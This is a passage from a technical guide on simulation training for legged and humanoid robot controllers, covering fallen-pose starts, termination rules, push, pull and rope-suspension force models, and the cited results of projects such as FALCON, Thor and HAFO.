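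The data also lacks lifted robots, but this is because nothing in the simulation lifts them. The usual terminations wouldn't end an episode when the robot hangs upright from a frame, since its torso is level, high off the ground and touching nothing. Deleting every termination would add robots lying on the floor but none hanging in the air. Resetting the robot to mid-air doesn't help much either, because a robot dropped from 1 metre lands after 0.45 seconds. To start the robot suspended, the simulation must also apply a force that holds it up.

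### Starting some episodes on the ground

If training doesn't include falls, the simplest remedy is to start some episodes from fallen poses. Picking joint angles and an orientation at random can leave an arm inside the floor, so developers often let the simulated robot settle into a pose under the simulator's physics. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025), a project on a four-legged robot with wheels, dropped the simulated robot from 1 to 2 metres and collected 100,000 poses to use as starting states. Others take poses from recordings of people getting up. *ROOF* (2026), a project on getting up under low obstacles, mixes recorded poses with constructed ones so that the robot starts on its front, its back and each side.

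The termination rules also have to change, or the robot will fail the height or tilt check on its first step. Ma, Yu and colleagues reset about 15 percent of their simulated G1s to random poses and exempt them from the posture rules for 3 seconds. If a robot is not up by then, the episode ends, which limits the time spent on hopeless attempts. With the 20-second episodes in the example above, the exempt period would account for up to 2.25 percent of all steps, 15 times the share in which the robot is falling. An upward pull of up to 200 newtons also helps these robots early in training and then fades out.

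In simulation, this recovery training raised the success rate on crawling, kneeling, sitting and breakdance-like motions from 70.5 to 90.1 percent. Success barely changed on ordinary recorded motions (98.4 to 98.3 percent) and on motions taken from videos (94.9 to 94.6 percent). The results show that practice on the floor can help with more than getting up, probably because the robot gets used to contact at its knees, hips and hands. The comparison changed the starts, the exemption and the upward pull together, so it doesn't show how much the starts contributed alone.

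Poses collected after a drop usually have the robot at rest, so they don't cover a robot that has just tripped and is still moving. Ma, Farshidian and Hutter (2023), in *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators*, included the fall by switching off the simulated motors for 0.04 to 1.5 seconds at the start of each episode. Depending on the delay, the policy took over while the robot was still tipping or after it had landed. Episodes ended only at the time limit.

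The robot, ALMA, has four legs and an arm and weighs about 58 kilograms. In simulation, it recovered from 98.9 percent of 2,560 falls, compared with 95.2 percent for a version that kept its arm folded. The policy also reduced the impact on the torso compared with freezing or damping the joints. But it is only an emergency controller, so it runs only if the previous controller detects the fall and hands over.

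### Fallen starts on difficult ground

A robot that can get up from a flat floor may still fail on stairs. *FR-Net* (Lu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained four-legged robots to get up on slopes, stairs, stones, beams and gaps. Every episode starts with the robot on its back and lasts 350 steps (7 seconds at 50 steps a second). A curriculum makes the terrain harder over ten levels. The policy has no camera, but a second network uses joint and orientation readings to estimate which of 13 body parts are touching something and how heavy the robot's main parts are.

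Lu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot was upright within five seconds and less than a metre from where it started. All the methods they compared succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at the first three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, FR-Net succeeded in 69.5 percent of attempts on rough ground, 64.1 percent on beams and 46.8 percent on gaps. Including "gaps" among the fallen starts in a configuration is therefore little evidence of how reliably the robot will get out of one.

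A robot trying to get up on stairs can also roll down them if a leg pushes against the vertical face of a step. Lu and colleagues penalized horizontal forces at the knees to prevent this. On real stairs with a slope of 38.5 degrees, the Go2 got up in a controlled way with their stability rewards and tumbled down without them. They tested 11 real settings, including grass, foam and a gap that two legs slipped into, but reported no success rates for them. They also suggest scaling down the policy's outputs on the real robot to soften aggressive movements.

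*UniReLo* (2026), which trains a humanoid to get up and walk on various kinds of ground, provides further evidence that starts should match the terrain. Removing the method that chooses fallen poses according to the terrain lowered recovery success by 5.6 percentage points on flat ground and by 24 points on a 15-degree slope.

Covering every combination of pose, movement and terrain quickly becomes impractical, an objection that Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise against earlier methods in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*. They align a small number of human recovery poses to the terrain and give the policy a depth camera to see the ground. Training then needs fewer combinations, but the policy depends on a camera that a fall could damage or a person's body could block.

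### Separate policies and a selector

Another approach is to leave the walking policy unchanged and train other policies for when the robot has fallen. Lee and colleagues did this for ANYmal with three policies and a selector network that picks one of them 50 times a second. Each of the four networks has its own starting states and rules for ending an episode.

| Network | Starting states | What ends an episode early |
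|---|---|---|
| Self-righting | Dropped from 0.5 m with random joint angles | Nothing |
| Standing up | Nearly upright, with random joint angles | Nothing |
| Walking | Close to the standing pose | A fall or a joint past its limit |
| Selector | Taken from any of the three policies above | Nothing |

The walking policy still trains with early termination, and fallen states are common only in the training data of the networks that need them. Lee and colleagues had found that a single policy trained on every behaviour slipped often and stood in overly cautious postures. Separate policies also let them find and fix problems one behaviour at a time.

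In tests on the real robot, ANYmal started from 50 fallen configurations and was disturbed 50 times while it stood or walked. It fell more than 100 times in total and failed to recover three times. The self-righting failures came from a small coverage gap. ANYmal's joints can turn through a full circle, and the policy failed when one had gone all the way round, because it had rarely met such large angles in training. The leg was in a familiar position, but the policy received an unfamiliar joint angle. Subtracting full turns from the reading would fix this without retraining.

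The drawbacks are the extra parts and the switching between them. The selector needs the torso's height as an input, but ANYmal's usual estimate drifts when the robot lies down or its feet slip, so Lee and colleagues had to train another network to estimate height from the joint angles and orientation. Without it, the selector sometimes chose the walking policy while the robot was on the ground, and in one test ANYmal jumped up and hit itself. A simpler selector with handwritten rules also worked, but it could switch to standing up at a bad moment and make the robot fall again.

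Lee and colleagues trained and tested only on flat ground and expected the controller to fail on steep or rough ground. FR-Net and other later projects have narrowed that gap, but using a selector creates a different problem when the robot is suspended. The selector uses a height estimate that relies on the robot standing or lying on the floor. If ANYmal hung from a crane with its legs in a standing position, the estimate would probably be its normal standing height, and the selector might well choose the walking policy. Even with a correct estimate, the selector could only choose among three policies, all designed for a robot on the ground.

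### One policy for walking and getting up

Recent projects more often train one policy for both walking and getting up. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained the 1.7-metre, 64.5-kilogram humanoid Tiangong 3.0 this way. Half of all resets start the robot at a random moment from recordings of people getting up, adapted to the robot, and the other half draw on recordings of both walking and getting up. Every 15 to 20 seconds, a push changes the robot's velocity by up to 5 metres per second forward or backward, five times the highest limit in the earlier comparison of configurations. These pushes are meant to knock the robot down so that the policy practises recovering from falls as well as from recorded poses.

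During training, the robot's torso height and tilt determine which reward it earns. When upright, it earns reward for following the commanded velocity. Otherwise, it earns reward for raising its torso. Another network rewards movements that resemble the recordings for the robot's current posture. The real robot runs only the trained policy.

The clearest evidence for varied starting states is a comparison between Fu and colleagues' policy and one trained on a single getting-up sequence. Both policies succeeded in all 1,000 simulated attempts from the pose where that sequence begins. From 1,000 random fallen poses, Fu and colleagues' policy succeeded 98.3 percent of the time and the single-sequence policy 49.7 percent, a difference that would not have appeared in a test from the training pose alone. HoST, a method trained specifically to stand up, did slightly better at 99.9 percent and was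 faster, but used more than three times as much mechanical work.

Suitable starting states were not enough by themselves. A version of the policy trained without the reward for imitating recordings followed velocity commands more accurately than the full version, with an average error of 0.07 metres per second instead of 0.13, but it never got up in the test that began from settled fallen poses. Training data can include a state thousands of times without the policy learning what to do in it.

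Fu and colleagues also pulled the fallen robot upward by the head to help it learn. The pull started at 400 newtons, about 63 percent of the robot's weight. Once the robot got up in more than 80 percent of attempts, the pull shrank by 20 newtons at each reset from a fallen state until it reached zero. The policy passed 80 percent and no longer had any assistance within about 1,900 of the 20,000 training iterations. Without the pull, it took about 16,900 iterations to reach 80 percent. The final success rate was 92 percent with a starting pull of 600 newtons and 95.5 percent with 400, although each figure comes from a single run.

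An auditor who searches the code for external forces could mistake this pull for adequate training for suspension. It takes part of the weight off the ground, as a rope does during a hanging start, but it acts only while the robot is down or tilted, always points straight up, and is absent for roughly the last 90 percent of training. The policy may have lost whatever it learned about being partly lifted, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether it had.

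The real Tiangong robot was kicked 47 times while standing. It stayed up five times, fell and got up 34 times, and triggered its hardware protection eight times. Excluding the protection stops, its success rate at getting up is 34 out of 34, but in about one kick in six it had no chance to recover by itself. While walking or running, it kept going or got up and continued in 20 of 21 trials, and triggered the protection in the other. Nobody measured the force of the kicks.

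These tests included robots lying on their front, back and side. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) tested only the front and back, so "recovers from falls" can cover different positions in different projects.

Neither training setup includes a person, although the list of real conditions includes handlers helping a fallen robot up. A policy that gets up by itself could make this more dangerous, because the robot may swing an arm or push off with a leg while someone is holding it. In simulation, Tiangong's peak joint torque averaged 307 newton-metres during successful recoveries, easily enough to injure someone in the way.

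### Training with whole-body contact

The usual termination rules end an episode as a failure when the robot sits down, crawls or rolls, although these are ordinary movements for a person. One solution is to end episodes only when the robot might damage itself. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) allows any part of the body to hit the ground and ends the episode only if the joints or the torso move too fast.

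In *Embrace Collisions*, Zhuang and Zhao (2025) give their G1 robot a series of target poses with a time for each, and end an episode if the robot is too far from a target when it is due. The limits include 0.5 metres for the torso's position and 1 radian (about 57 degrees) for its rotation. The robot may lie down if the target pose is lying down. The limits have to be wide because the robot cannot copy many recorded human movements exactly.

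Loosening the terminations did not settle which motions to train on. AMASS, a large human motion dataset, consists mostly of recordings of people standing. The table shows how often the simulated G1 completed two types of motion after training on all of AMASS or on a small selection with many extreme postures.

| Motion | Trained on all of AMASS | Trained on selected motions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up from the ground | 1.45% | 94.30% |
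| Dancing while standing | 100% | 100% |

Both policies had the same termination rules and number of training iterations. The policy trained with all of AMASS learned no posture lower than a squat and did not put its hands on the floor. AMASS includes people getting up, so checking only whether the motion was present would have suggested that it was covered. But the motion was too rare to affect the policy, even with 4,096 robots training at once.

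A policy trained on selected motions learns little beyond them, and Zhuang and Zhao write that general ability was not their main concern. Their method also needs a source of target poses while the robot is running, and in the tests a laptop replayed them from a recording. The simulated robot finished one breakdance move with its legs alone, but the real robot had to support itself with its hands. Those hands were made of soft rubber but were rigid in the simulation.

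For handling, the main omission in this training is contact with anything other than the ground or the robot's own body. The training exposes the G1 to forces on its hips, back and elbows, which is more than training for walking provides. But the ground only pushes, so the training doesn't cover a sideways pull on the wrist or a grip that holds an arm when the robot tries to move it away.

### Terminations that block later additions

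Before adding hands and ropes to the simulation, developers need to check the termination rules, because a rule written for falls can end the episode as soon as the new force appears. NVIDIA's limit of 1 newton on the torso is about the weight of a small apple, so a hand simulated as a solid object and placed on the robot's back ends the episode almost at once. The configuration then appears to include handling, but the data contains almost none.

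The table shows what would happen under each type of rule if the simulation included three conditions from the list. It assumes that the rope is a force applied to the shoulders and that the hand is a solid object.

| Termination | Lying on the floor | Hanging upright from a rope | Standing while a hand holds the torso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force on the torso | Ends | Continues | Ends |
| Tilt limit | Ends | Continues unless the robot swings too far | Continues unless the person tips the robot too far |
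| Minimum torso height | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Distance from a target motion | Continues if the target is also lying down | Ends if the rope lifts the robot too far from the target | Ends if the hand keeps the robot too far from the target |
| Time limit only | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Zhuang and Zhao's rule works well when the robot is on the floor but poorly when a person is holding it, since the person keeps it from reaching its target. A minimum height works poorly on the floor but well under restraint, since it has no effect on a robot held upright.

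The exemption that Ma, Yu and colleagues use for fallen robots could work here too. A developer can assign a fixed share of the simulated robots to the new condition and suspend only the termination rules that conflict with it, while the other robots keep their usual rules. To check whether the exemption works, the developer can record which rule ended each episode, separately for each condition. If episodes with a hand on the torso last half a second on average, the policy gets 25 steps of practice from each one instead of 1,000.

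## Add pushes, pulls and suspension

Once the termination rules allow it, a developer can add outside forces to the simulation by instantly changing the robot's velocity, applying a force to a body part for a set time, or connecting a body part to a moving point with a spring and damper. This choice determines which real conditions can occur in training, whatever ranges the developer then picks.

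### Sudden velocity changes

All five configurations compared earlier use velocity changes as their pushes. The usual measure of such a push is its impulse, which is force multiplied by time, or equivalently mass multiplied by the change in velocity:

$$J = \int F\,dt = m\,\Delta v$$

For a 47-kilogram humanoid such as the H1, a push of 1 metre per second is an impulse of 47 newton-seconds, the same as a shove of 235 newtons lasting a fifth of a second. The limit of 0.4 metres per second that Yu and colleagues chose for the X2 would be only about 19 newton-seconds on the H1.

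After a push, the robot's body is moving too fast for where its feet are. If the robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum with its centre of mass at height $h$, it can stop after a velocity change of $\Delta v$ by placing a foot about $\Delta v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead. With $h$ at 0.9 metres, a push that adds 1 metre per second calls for a step of about 30 centimetres. Velocity changes train this kind of recovery and take little compute to simulate, which probably explains their popularity.

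However, the force of a push ends before the policy receives its next observation, so the robot never has anything to lean against. A push also cannot keep the robot's feet off the ground for long. An upward velocity change of 1 metre per second lifts the robot 5 centimetres, and it lands after 0.2 seconds.

A policy that recovers from brief pushes can't necessarily withstand long ones. *SAC-Loco* (2025), a project on four-legged robots, describes an earlier method that withstood large impulses but was ineffective against large persistent forces. Moderate forces may be less of a problem, since the Laikago policies described earlier tolerated 50 newtons for five seconds in simulation without being trained for it.

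### Forces that last for a set time

The developer can instead choose a body part, a direction, a strength and a duration, and the simulator applies that force at every physics step. A person who pulls with 100 newtons for 5 seconds delivers an impulse of 500 newton-seconds. Matching that would take almost 11 pushes of 1 metre per second, all in the same direction.

On a frictionless floor, this pull would accelerate the H1 to 10.6 metres per second. On a normal floor, the robot can stay where it is because friction pushes back on its feet with the same 100 newtons. This requires a friction coefficient of at least 100/461, or 0.22. The robot also has to lean away from the person. If the pull is horizontal and acts at height $z$, the centre of mass has to shift by

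$$d = \frac{F z}{m g}$$

to keep the pressure under the middle of the feet. For a pull at a height of 1 metre, the shift is 22 centimetres, as long as the X2's whole foot. A velocity push gives the policy no reason to learn this posture, because without the pull the robot would fall over.

The same thing happens when the person lets go. The robot is suddenly leaning 22 centimetres with nothing holding it, and must step at once. Training should therefore include the release, and vary its timing enough that the policy does not rely on a fixed pull duration.

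A preset force doesn't respond to the robot's movement. A person's pull usually slackens when the robot steps towards them, but a preset pull of 100 newtons stays at 100 newtons. This makes preset forces useless for suspension, because no constant force holds the robot at a steady height and brings it back when it moves. With a constant upward force of 450 newtons, the H1 stays on the floor with 11 newtons on its feet. With 470 newtons, it rises 2.4 metres in five seconds and keeps accelerating.

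### Springs and dampers with a moving anchor

A spring and damper solve this problem because their force depends on where the robot is:

$$F = K_p\,(x_{\text{anchor}} - x) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{anchor}} - \dot{x})$$

Here $x$ is the attachment point on the robot, $K_p$ is the spring's stiffness, and $K_d$ is the damper's strength. The developer moves the anchor the way a hoist operator moves a hook.

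With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the H1 hangs at rest when the anchor is 23 centimetres above the attachment point, where the spring carries all 461 newtons of its weight. Raising the anchor through those 23 centimetres gradually reduces the load on the feet from 461 newtons to zero, and lowering it restores the load. The same mechanism therefore covers lifting, hanging, and the partly loaded stage of a hanging start. Without the damper, the robot would bounce about once a second, but damping of about 610 newton-seconds per metre would stop this.

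This simple spring differs from a rope in two ways. It pushes the robot down if the attachment point rises above the anchor, and it holds the robot too firmly sideways. Moving the H1 10 centimetres to one side takes 200 newtons against this spring, but only about 46 if the robot hangs one metre below a real hook. A more realistic model applies the force only along the line of the rope and only when the rope is taut:

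$$T = \max\left(0,\; K_p\,(\ell - \ell_0) + K_d\,\dot{\ell}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the distance from the anchor to the attachment point and $\ell_0$ is the length of the slack rope. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, use a one-sided spring of this kind for the opposite case, a surface that pushes back only when the robot's hand presses into it. Their simulated surface has no friction, so the hands never meet a sideways load in training.

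The attachment point also needs checking. Gravity turns the hanging robot upright if this point is above the centre of mass, as with a rope at the shoulders, and tips the robot over if it is below.

The table compares the three examples for the 47-kilogram robot.

| Event | Outside force | Duration | Impulse | Load on the feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 1 m/s | Gone after the velocity change | One simulation step | 47 N·s | 461 N once the robot is steady |
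| Person pulling horizontally | 100 N | 5 s | 500 N·s | 461 N |
| Hoist carrying the whole weight | 461 N upward | As long as the robot hangs | 2,305 N·s every 5 s | 0 N |

Impulse is useful for comparing the push with the pull, but it is a poor measure of the hoist's effect, because the floor also supplies 2,305 newton-seconds every five seconds to a robot standing on it. On the hoist, the feet have nothing to press on, so the policy can no longer use them to balance.

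The next table shows which conditions each model can produce.

| Condition | Velocity change | Force for a set time | Spring and damper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief shove | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the anchor jerks briefly |
| Steady pull on an arm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pull that weakens when the robot gives way | No | No | Yes |
| Feet carrying half the weight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hanging at a steady height | No | No | Yes |
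| Jolt from a slack rope going taut | The jolt only | Only at a preset moment | Yes, if the spring only pulls |
| Several people holding the robot | No | Only as fixed forces at several points | Roughly, with several springs |

Pushes, pulls and suspension can all be used in the same training run. A velocity push is still the easiest way to simulate a shove, and there is no reason to remove it when adding a rope.

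### FALCON: hand forces within the motors' limits

A strong force at the start of training knocks the robot over before the policy has learned anything, so developers usually increase forces gradually. *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1, to carry loads, pull carts and open doors. One network controls the legs and waist, and another controls the arms. The two networks train together, and both receive the last five readings from all the joints.

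The forces act on both hands, at a random point between the wrist and the far end of the hand. Their size depends on what the arm can withstand in its current pose. A force $f$ on the hand loads the arm's joints with torques $J^{\top} f$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) describes how the hand moves when each joint turns. Together with the torque $\tau^g$ that holds up the arm's own weight, this must stay within the motor limits:

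$$-\tau^{\text{lim}} \le \tau^g + J^{\top} f \le \tau^{\text{lim}}$$

For each direction $i$, the program estimates the largest permissible force from the joint that would reach its limit first:

$$f_i^{\max} = \min_j \frac{\tau_j^{\text{lim}} - \tau_j^g}{|J_{ji}| + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Suppose each newton at the hand loads the elbow with 0.3 newton-metres and the wrist with 0.1. If the elbow motor has 20 newton-metres to spare and the wrist motor has 4, the elbow could withstand 67 newtons but the wrist only 40, so the limit is 40. The program then splits this limit at random among the three directions, so that the hand doesn't get the maximum force in all of them at once.

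A scale factor between 0 and 1 multiplies the result and increases during training. To test the effect of the torque limits, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also trained a version that drew forces from a fixed range regardless of the arm's pose. Its scale factor stalled at 0.6 because the forces kept exceeding what the motors could deliver. At the highest force level tested, its error in following arm movements was 0.61, compared with 0.36 for the version with torque limits. Its arm error was also higher with no force applied (0.42 against 0.23), so training with excessive forces had worsened ordinary arm control.

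On a real G1 walking with 1.2 kilograms in each hand, FALCON's arm error was 0.39, compared with 1.81 for a version that trained only the legs with the same forces and used a simple PD controller for the arms. Both followed the commanded walking speed about equally well. In demonstrations, the robots handled loads of up to 20 newtons, cart-pulling forces of up to 100 newtons, and door-opening forces of up to 40 newtons.

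For someone auditing the training against the list of handling conditions, the details are less encouraging:

- While the robot walks, horizontal forces always point against its direction of travel. This suits a cart, but a person leading the robot by the hand pulls it forward.
- In the main comparison, the upward force was at most 50 newtons per hand, or 29 percent of the G1's weight for both hands together. A version with a supposedly wider range allowed 100 newtons horizontally and downward but only 5 upward, so it was narrower in the direction that matters for lifting.
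- Nothing pulls on the torso, shoulders or legs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the absence of twisting forces, and mention collaborative lifting as a task it rules out.

The training also includes velocity pushes of 1 metre per second every five seconds, but these don't fill any of the three gaps.

Gradually increasing the force doesn't guarantee a reliable policy either. In *FAME*, Pudasaini, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a simulated humanoid kept standing with random forces on its hands, in five arm positions and at varying torso heights. The basic policy succeeded in 29 percent of cases, one trained with a curriculum alone in 51 percent, and their full method in 74 percent.

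### Thor: learning to lean

FALCON's policies learned to lean against heavy loads without a specific reward for it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Thor*, add one. From the forces on the hands, they calculate how far the centre of mass should be from the midpoint between the feet, which for a horizontal pull gives the same shift $d$ as the formula above. The reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(d - d^*)^2}{0.0225}\right)$$

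where $d$ is now the actual shift and $d^*$ the calculated one. A robot with exactly the right lean earns 1, and one that is 15 centimetres off earns 0.37. The policy itself never receives the hand forces, which only the reward and the part of the training algorithm that estimates future rewards can use. It has to work out how far to lean from its joints and orientation.

The curriculum has two stages. In the first, the robot learns to move steadily under weak forces. The second adds extreme forces with random strengths and directions. As in FALCON, they act only on the hands.

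Li, Shi and colleagues had a real G1 pull on a horizontal rope at hand height in 20 trials per setting. They recorded the highest force during ten seconds of stable pulling.

| Pulling with both hands | Thor | Thor without the lean reward | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking backward | 167.7 N | 104.6 N | 99.3 N |
| Walking forward | 145.5 N | 103.6 N | 83.3 N |
| Standing, pulling straight back | 59.9 N | 54.1 N | 53.4 N |
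| Standing, pulling straight forward | 35.4 N | 30.9 N | 27.1 N |

The lean reward made a large difference to walking and a small one to standing. Thor towed a 1.7-tonne car in 80 percent of attempts, while FALCON never moved it.

The standing results are more relevant to handling because people are likely to grab a robot that is standing still. Li, Shi and colleagues tested seven combinations of direction and number of hands with the robot standing in place. It exceeded 100 newtons in only one, when pulling diagonally backward with both hands. In most directions, a person pulling with 100 newtons would therefore probably make a standing G1 step or fall, even with one of the strongest policies available for this robot.

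Leaning also stops working as the robot leaves the ground, because Thor's calculation depends on the feet carrying some weight. Once the feet carry no weight, the robot cannot correct its balance by pressing harder on the toes or heels. It comes to rest only with its centre of mass directly below the point that holds it up, so a reward for leaning serves no purpose.

### The same forces with a different reward

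In *FACET*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that adding a force to the simulation is not enough by itself. They trained policies for the four-legged Go2 with forces that lasted 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and peaked at 80 to 200 newtons. If the forces rose and fell linearly, their impulses were 16 to 60 newton-seconds.

One policy earned its reward for keeping to the commanded velocity whatever happened. The other earned it for moving as if a spring and damper connected the robot to a target position:

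$$m\,\ddot{x}_{\text{ref}} = K_p\,(x_{\text{des}} - x_{\text{ref}}) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{des}} - \dot{x}_{\text{ref}}) + f_{\text{ext}}$$

In FACET, the spring describes how the robot should respond to the outside force $f_{\text{ext}}$. With a soft spring, the robot should give way and then return. The equation for a rope looks similar, but its spring produces the outside force. An auditor who finds a spring and damper in a training configuration needs to check which of these they represent, because FACET's spring never lifts the robot.

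Both policies were trained with the same distribution of forces. In simulation, the velocity-following policy withstood medium impulses but failed at larger ones, while FACET's policy could withstand up to 200 newton-seconds by moving with the force. *SAC-Loco* notes that FACET's success rate falls once forces exceed 500 newtons.

### HAFO: training with a rope

In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to start up and stay steady while hanging from a rope, and to walk after landing. They describe HAFO as the first walking controller to run stably and start safely while suspended. Like FALCON, it has separate policies for the legs and upper body and is trained with random forces on the hands. Its training also includes random pushes and a simulated rope.

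The rope is a spring and damper that acts on the robot's body:

$$m\,\ddot{x} = K_p\,(x_{\text{des}} - x) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{des}} - \dot{x}) + f_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $x_{\text{des}}$ is the position the rope pulls towards, and $f_{\text{ext}}$ is the external force other than the rope's. Dong and colleagues move the desired position of the pelvis to adjust the tension, which shifts the robot's weight between the ground and the rope. In their comparison, a spring without a damper made the robot oscillate strongly. The equation has no slack length, so it shares the weaknesses of the simple spring described above.

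#### The curriculum

The rope forces start small and increase during training. Dong and colleagues also randomize where the force acts, its on-off cycle, and when it drops out. The dropouts matter because a robot that has adapted to a rope also has to cope when the rope goes slack.

A second curriculum applies to the arms, which follow recorded human movements. Early in training they make only a fraction of each movement:

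$$q_{\text{curr}} = q_0 + \alpha\,(q_{\text{tar}} - q_0)$$

where $q_0$ is the current joint angle, $q_{\text{tar}}$ is the angle in the recording, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, an arm that should rise by 60 degrees aims for 30. This keeps the swinging arms from upsetting the legs before the leg policy can balance.

The paper gives no stiffness, damping or maximum force for the rope, and no schedule for increasing it. Another team would have to find these values by trial and error, perhaps starting from a calculation like the one for the H1 above. The paper's domain randomization table lists friction, masses, gains and delay, in mostly the same ranges as FALCON. It doesn't list the rope, so anyone who checks only that table would miss it.

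#### Rewards that depend on rope tension

HAFO rewards the robot for different behavior on the ground and on the rope. Several reward terms apply only when the rope force is zero, and others only when it is above zero.

| What the term rewards or penalizes | Weight | No rope force | Rope force above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded forward and sideways velocity | 2.0 each | On | Off |
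| Following the commanded turning speed | 6.0 | On | Off |
| Torso at the wrong height | −10 | On | Off |
| Torso rolling or pitching | −1.0 | On | Off |
| Legs close to their default pose | 3.0 | Off | On |
| Extra penalty for fast joint movement | −0.008 | Off | On |
| Extra penalty for abrupt changes in output | −0.01 | Off | On |
| Arms following their target movement | 4.0 | On | On |
| Tilted torso | −7.0 | On | On |

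Smaller penalties for joint torque and acceleration also switch on with the rope. Most of the choices make physical sense. A hanging robot can keep its legs still, but it can't walk or control its height, and it will swing a little whatever it does. Penalizing it for what it can't control would only encourage it to struggle.

The threshold of zero is more questionable, because a rope that pulls with 5 newtons switches off the walking reward just as one that carries the whole robot does, even though the robot can walk normally under such a light pull. The policy may therefore learn to stand still when tugged lightly. A developer who wants the robot to keep walking on a taut safety rope could instead switch the rewards according to the load on the feet.

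The policy receives only the usual readings and commands, not the tension. During training, only the critic (the network that estimates future rewards) receives the external forces.

Those readings probably contain enough information. Under the PD formula, a knee supporting weight sits slightly away from its target. When the robot hangs, the knee carries only the lower leg and this gap almost disappears. A policy trained on both cases can learn to respond differently to them. Dong and colleagues report that theirs switches between walking and hanging behaviour without a separate selector or handwritten rules. This avoids the problem with ANYmal's height-based selector.

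#### Results in simulation

Dong and colleagues tested the policies in a second simulator, where they lifted the robot, let it hang and lowered it. They measured how abruptly each policy's output changed and how far the arms were from their targets. Lower values are better for both.

| Policy | Change in output | Arm error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| HAFO | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| HAFO without a learned arm policy | 1.60 | 0.27 |
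| HAFO without force training | 4.52 | 1.16 |
| Baseline, trained legs with arms replaying movements | 2.49 | 0.27 |
| Baseline, trained legs with fixed arms | 5.66 | 0.29 |

The paper's text swaps HAFO's two values and gives 0.38 as the arm error. The table must be right, because otherwise the last baseline's average arm error would be 5.66 radians, nearly a full turn.

The output changed about 12 times as much without the force training and about four times as much without the learned arm policy. Both contribute, but the force training appears to matter more. The comparison removes the whole force module, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rope from that of the other forces or the rewards that switch with it.

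The baselines' results also varied widely. The baseline that replays arm movements had an average change of 2.49 with a spread of 2.38, so it may have hung fairly calmly at some times and thrashed at others. A single calm test would not show that such a policy is safe on a frame.

With HAFO, the simulated G1 also recovered from ordinary pushes of 250 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds, both from the side and from the front or back. Each push has an impulse of 50 newton-seconds, equivalent to a velocity push of about 1.4 metres per second on a 35-kilogram robot.

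#### Trials on the real G1

Dong and colleagues started the policy on a physical G1 while it was hanging, and it settled quickly. This removes several steps from the usual hanging start. The average change in output was 0.19 during these starts and 0.43 when the robot worked in the air under remote control, in a test that covered lifting, operating and landing. In demonstrations, the robot cleaned a window while suspended and walked on after being lifted onto a platform. Their project page also lists a video of the robot being carried up high steps, under human-robot interaction.

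HAFO was the only policy Dong and colleagues compared that completed the full sequence of lifting, operating and landing. The baseline oscillated violently. They explain that it treated the rope's normal swing as a loss of balance and made emergency movements that worsened the swinging. This explanation closely matches Cix Liv's account of DeREK, and it comes from a team that could run a suspended robot with and without the relevant training.

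A rough calculation supports the explanation. A robot that swings by 10 degrees on a one-metre rope, with its torso in line with the rope, rotates at up to 0.55 radians per second. *CrossBFM* and *ViLoMan* add about the same rotation, 0.52 radians per second, in their strongest training pushes. A quick step is a good response to such a rotation on the ground, but in the air it can set off the cycle of corrections described for DeREK. The rope also swings back every second or so, which for the policy resembles a new push.

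Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, for example by holding the rope still or by recording the baseline's response to the same torso movements on the ground. The simulated comparison without force training makes the explanation more plausible, but the baseline could also oscillate for other reasons, such as joint gains that are too high for unloaded legs.

#### What HAFO leaves open

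The hardware evidence comes from one type of robot. Dong and colleagues extended the method to the 70-kilogram H1-2 with few parameter changes, but only in simulation. For the suspended G1, they report averages and spreads but not the number of trials or the failure rate, so readers can't estimate how likely a hanging start is to fail.

The rope is also fairly easy for the controller to handle, because it pulls at its attachment points and otherwise leaves the robot's limbs free. A person who lifts the robot may hold it under the arms, press its elbows against its body, or shift their grip when it moves. HAFO's training includes random forces on the hands, which might help, but the video of the robot being carried shows only that the controller worked at least once. Dong and colleagues did not measure the force of the robot's movements on the person carrying it.

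## Simulate people holding, carrying or restraining the robot

People are harder to simulate than ropes because they can change their grip and react to the robot. Designers also have to decide whether the robot should resist, give way or stop what it is doing when a person handles it, a choice that seldom arises with ropes.

### Why people are hard to simulate

A hand holds the robot by friction, so its grip can slip. If it squeezes the robot's forearm from two sides with a force $N$ on each side, it can resist a pull along the arm of at most $2\mu N$. With 50 newtons on each side and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the forearm starts to slide at a pull of 50 newtons. Skin and muscle also deform, which changes the area of contact. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a Unitree G1 to hug people and to let them move its arms, and they acknowledge that their simulated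 forces leave out both friction and the softness of human tissue. They chose not to rely on the simulator's own collision forces, which are often noisy, act at isolated points, and occur only when the robot hits something.

Several people can also hold the robot at once, and their forces may cancel. If two people pull the torso in opposite directions with 50 newtons each, the net force is zero, but the robot can hardly move. Random forces at several points rarely balance like this, and they don't hold the robot back when it moves. Even studies of physical contact often omit this case. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies a force to one hand at a time and leaves simultaneous forces to future work.

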